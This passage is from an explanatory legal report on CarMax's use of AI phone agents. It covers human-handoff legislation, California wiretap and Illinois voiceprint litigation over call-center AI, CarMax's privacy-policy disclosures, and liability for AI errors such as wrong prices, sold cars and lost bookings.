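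Suppliers are already adapting. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handoffs to humans into their AI products. Zendesk has also stopped charging clients for the AI's part of conversations that a human finishes.

A federal bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would go further. It would require companies to tell callers at the start of a customer service call that an AI is handling it, and to transfer them to a person in the United States on request, according to TCPAWorld's *TALK TO A HUMAN OR PAY THE PRICE* (2025). The House version requires the transfer "right away" and suggests a simple voice command such as "agent", according to Congress.wiki's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025). Companies would certify to the FTC each year that they had complied.

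The bill has little chance of passing in its current form. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced it on July 29, 2025, and Congress Docket's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action after the bill went to committee that day. It will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and supporters would then have to introduce it again. Its customer service rules would take effect a year after the president signed it.

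Federal agencies have considered narrower rules. In August 2024, the Biden administration said the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would write a rule to let customers of banks and other financial companies reach a person by pressing a single button. It also said the FCC would consider similar requirements for phone, internet and cable companies. Neither plan would have covered a call to a store about a used car.

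### May an outside supplier listen to and record the call?

Federal wiretap law generally allows a call to be recorded if one party consents. CarMax is a party, so it can consent to Sierra recording the call. California and several other states require everyone's consent. The California Invasion of Privacy Act lets a caller sue for $5,000 per violation without proving financial loss. A class of 10,000 callers could win $50 million, which explains why the law attracts class actions.

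One part of that act forbids secretly listening to other people's conversations. A company doesn't break this rule by listening to its own calls, so plaintiffs argue that the AI supplier is an outsider listening in. Suppliers reply that they only provide a tool the company uses, like a tape recorder.

Federal judges in California have disagreed about when this defense works. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a judge accepted it because the supplier had not used the data for its own purposes. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge held that the defense fails if the supplier is capable of doing so, even if it has not. The second test is much harder for an AI company to pass, because customers' conversations are useful for improving its products.

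*Ambriz v. Google* applied the second test to call-center AI. The plaintiffs had called companies including Verizon and Hulu, which used Google's software. They alleged that Google's AI listened to the calls, transcribed them and suggested replies to employees, all without the callers' consent. Google pointed to its terms of service, under which it wouldn't train its models on clients' data without their permission. In February 2025, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed, reasoning that Google had the capability to use the data if it could do so with a client's permission.

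*Taylor v. ConverseNow* is closer to CarMax's situation, because the AI answered the phone itself. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's restaurant to order pizza and gave her name, address and card details. She alleged that she was talking to an AI assistant from ConverseNow, which recorded the call without her knowledge. ConverseNow argued that it was only an extension of Domino's. In August 2025, a federal judge let her case go ahead too, because she had plausibly alleged that ConverseNow could use the calls to improve its own products.

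ConverseNow's software can be accused of eavesdropping even though Taylor spoke directly to it, because she thought she was dealing only with Domino's, and a separate company, ConverseNow, received her words.

Both rulings came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. The judges allowed the cases to continue but did not find that Google or ConverseNow had broken the law. Neither case involved CarMax or Sierra.

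A company can avoid much of this risk by getting consent. If the greeting says the call may be recorded, callers who stay on the line have probably agreed to the recording. They could still argue that they didn't agree to another company listening. Adding a sentence such as "Our AI provider records and processes this call" would weaken that argument.

Some states also regulate voiceprints, which are measurements of a voice that can identify the speaker. Illinois, which has the strictest of these laws, requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a voiceprint. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

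An ordinary recording isn't a voiceprint, and an AI agent can transcribe a question about a car without identifying the caller. The law could apply if a company used callers' voices to verify their identity. It might also apply to software that separates a caller from other speakers, depending on whether the software's measurements could identify a person. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a federal judge in Illinois let a customer sue over an AI that took drive-through orders, because he alleged that it analyzed features of his voice, such as pitch, that could identify him. There is no public evidence that CarMax's agents create voiceprints.

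### What CarMax tells callers

In its privacy policy of June 24, 2026, CarMax (2026) states only that it "may utilize an AI assistant with telephone calls and text messages", although its phone agents had already been live for several weeks. The May 2025 version mentioned a few uses of AI but not AI on the phone (CarMax, 2025).

That delay doesn't show that CarMax broke a disclosure law. Maine's law requires a clear notice to consumers if the AI might mislead them, and CarMax could give that notice at the start of the call. A privacy policy would be a poor substitute, since few people read one before phoning a store.

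The greeting matters more, but CarMax does not appear to have published its wording. In the policy, CarMax promises "appropriate disclosures at the time of the call" when it records calls to its customer service centers. The policy doesn't specify whether the greeting identifies the voice as an AI or mentions Sierra. It is also unclear whether the promise covers calls to stores, which the AI agents answer too. A few test calls would answer most of these questions.

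The policy is also relevant to the argument that a supplier is only a tool. CarMax authorizes its service providers to use customers' information only as necessary to serve CarMax or comply with the law. This restriction would help Sierra under the *Noom* test if Sierra follows it. It might not be enough under the capability test, since Google's promise not to train on clients' data without permission didn't end the *Ambriz* case.

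CarMax tells customers in its policy that it uses their "communications with us" to train and operate AI features, including conversational assistants. Sierra can argue that it is working for CarMax if it uses recordings to improve only CarMax's agents, but a caller could more easily argue that Sierra was using the conversation for itself if the recordings also improved the agents it sells to other companies. The policy does not name Sierra or describe how it uses the recordings.

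A notice on CarMax's website treats use of the site as consent to monitoring by a vendor. The notice doesn't cover phone calls, so using the site to find a store's number doesn't count as consent to have the call recorded.

### Who answers for a wrong price, a sold car or a lost booking?

A company is generally responsible for what its AI tells customers. Utah law explicitly rules out the defense that an AI made the illegal statement, for the consumer laws that the state's consumer protection division enforces. In other states, ordinary law usually leads to the same result, because the company chose to let the AI speak to its customers.

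The best-known example is a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. A British Columbia tribunal rejected both arguments and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind US courts, but many would probably find its reasoning persuasive.

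A car buyer misled about a price would have a harder time proving a loss than Moffatt, who had already paid for his flights when he learned the truth. If CarMax's agent told a caller that a $27,000 car costs $17,000, she would see the right price in the paperwork before she paid. She usually couldn't force CarMax to sell at $17,000 either, because nearly every state generally requires a signed document for a contract to sell goods for $500 or more. Her loss might be only the gas and time she spent on the trip.

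Consumer protection law can still apply. A misleading price can violate the FTC Act even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone, but only the government can enforce it. State laws often let customers sue as well, though many require them to show a financial loss. An agent that routinely left mandatory fees out of its quotes would pose a greater legal risk than one that misread a single price. In March, the FTC sent letters to dealers about advertised prices that left out such fees.

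The same distinction applies to sold cars. A regulator is unlikely to act if an agent using an outdated stock list sends one customer to see a car that sold an hour earlier. But if this happens every week and salespeople then offer the visitors more expensive cars, it starts to look like bait-and-switch advertising. California's Combating Auto Retail Scams Act, passed in 2025 and effective in October 2026, bars dealers from misrepresenting whether a car is available at the advertised price.

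According to the Florida Attorney General, CarMax agreed in a settlement with Florida and other states not to describe its vehicles as "safe". The settlement concerned open recalls, which are unrepaired safety defects. If a father asks whether a car would be safe for his teenage daughter, a language model could easily say yes. Developers should test how the agent answers that question before it takes calls.

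A lost booking is the hardest of these mistakes to base a legal claim on. The customer hasn't paid for the appointment, and the agent's spoken confirmation may be hard to prove without the recording. She might recover her travel costs in small claims court if she could show that CarMax carelessly misinformed her, but few people would go to that trouble.

If CarMax confirms bookings by text, the customer would have written proof, but using the text service could also affect where she can bring a claim. CarMax's text-message terms (CarMax, 2022) require users to give up class actions and may require them to take disputes to individual, private arbitration instead of court. Those terms may or may not cover a mistake that the AI made on the phone, depending on their exact scope. CarMax's contract with Sierra may determine which company ultimately pays for such a mistake, but the customer can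 still bring her complaint to CarMax.
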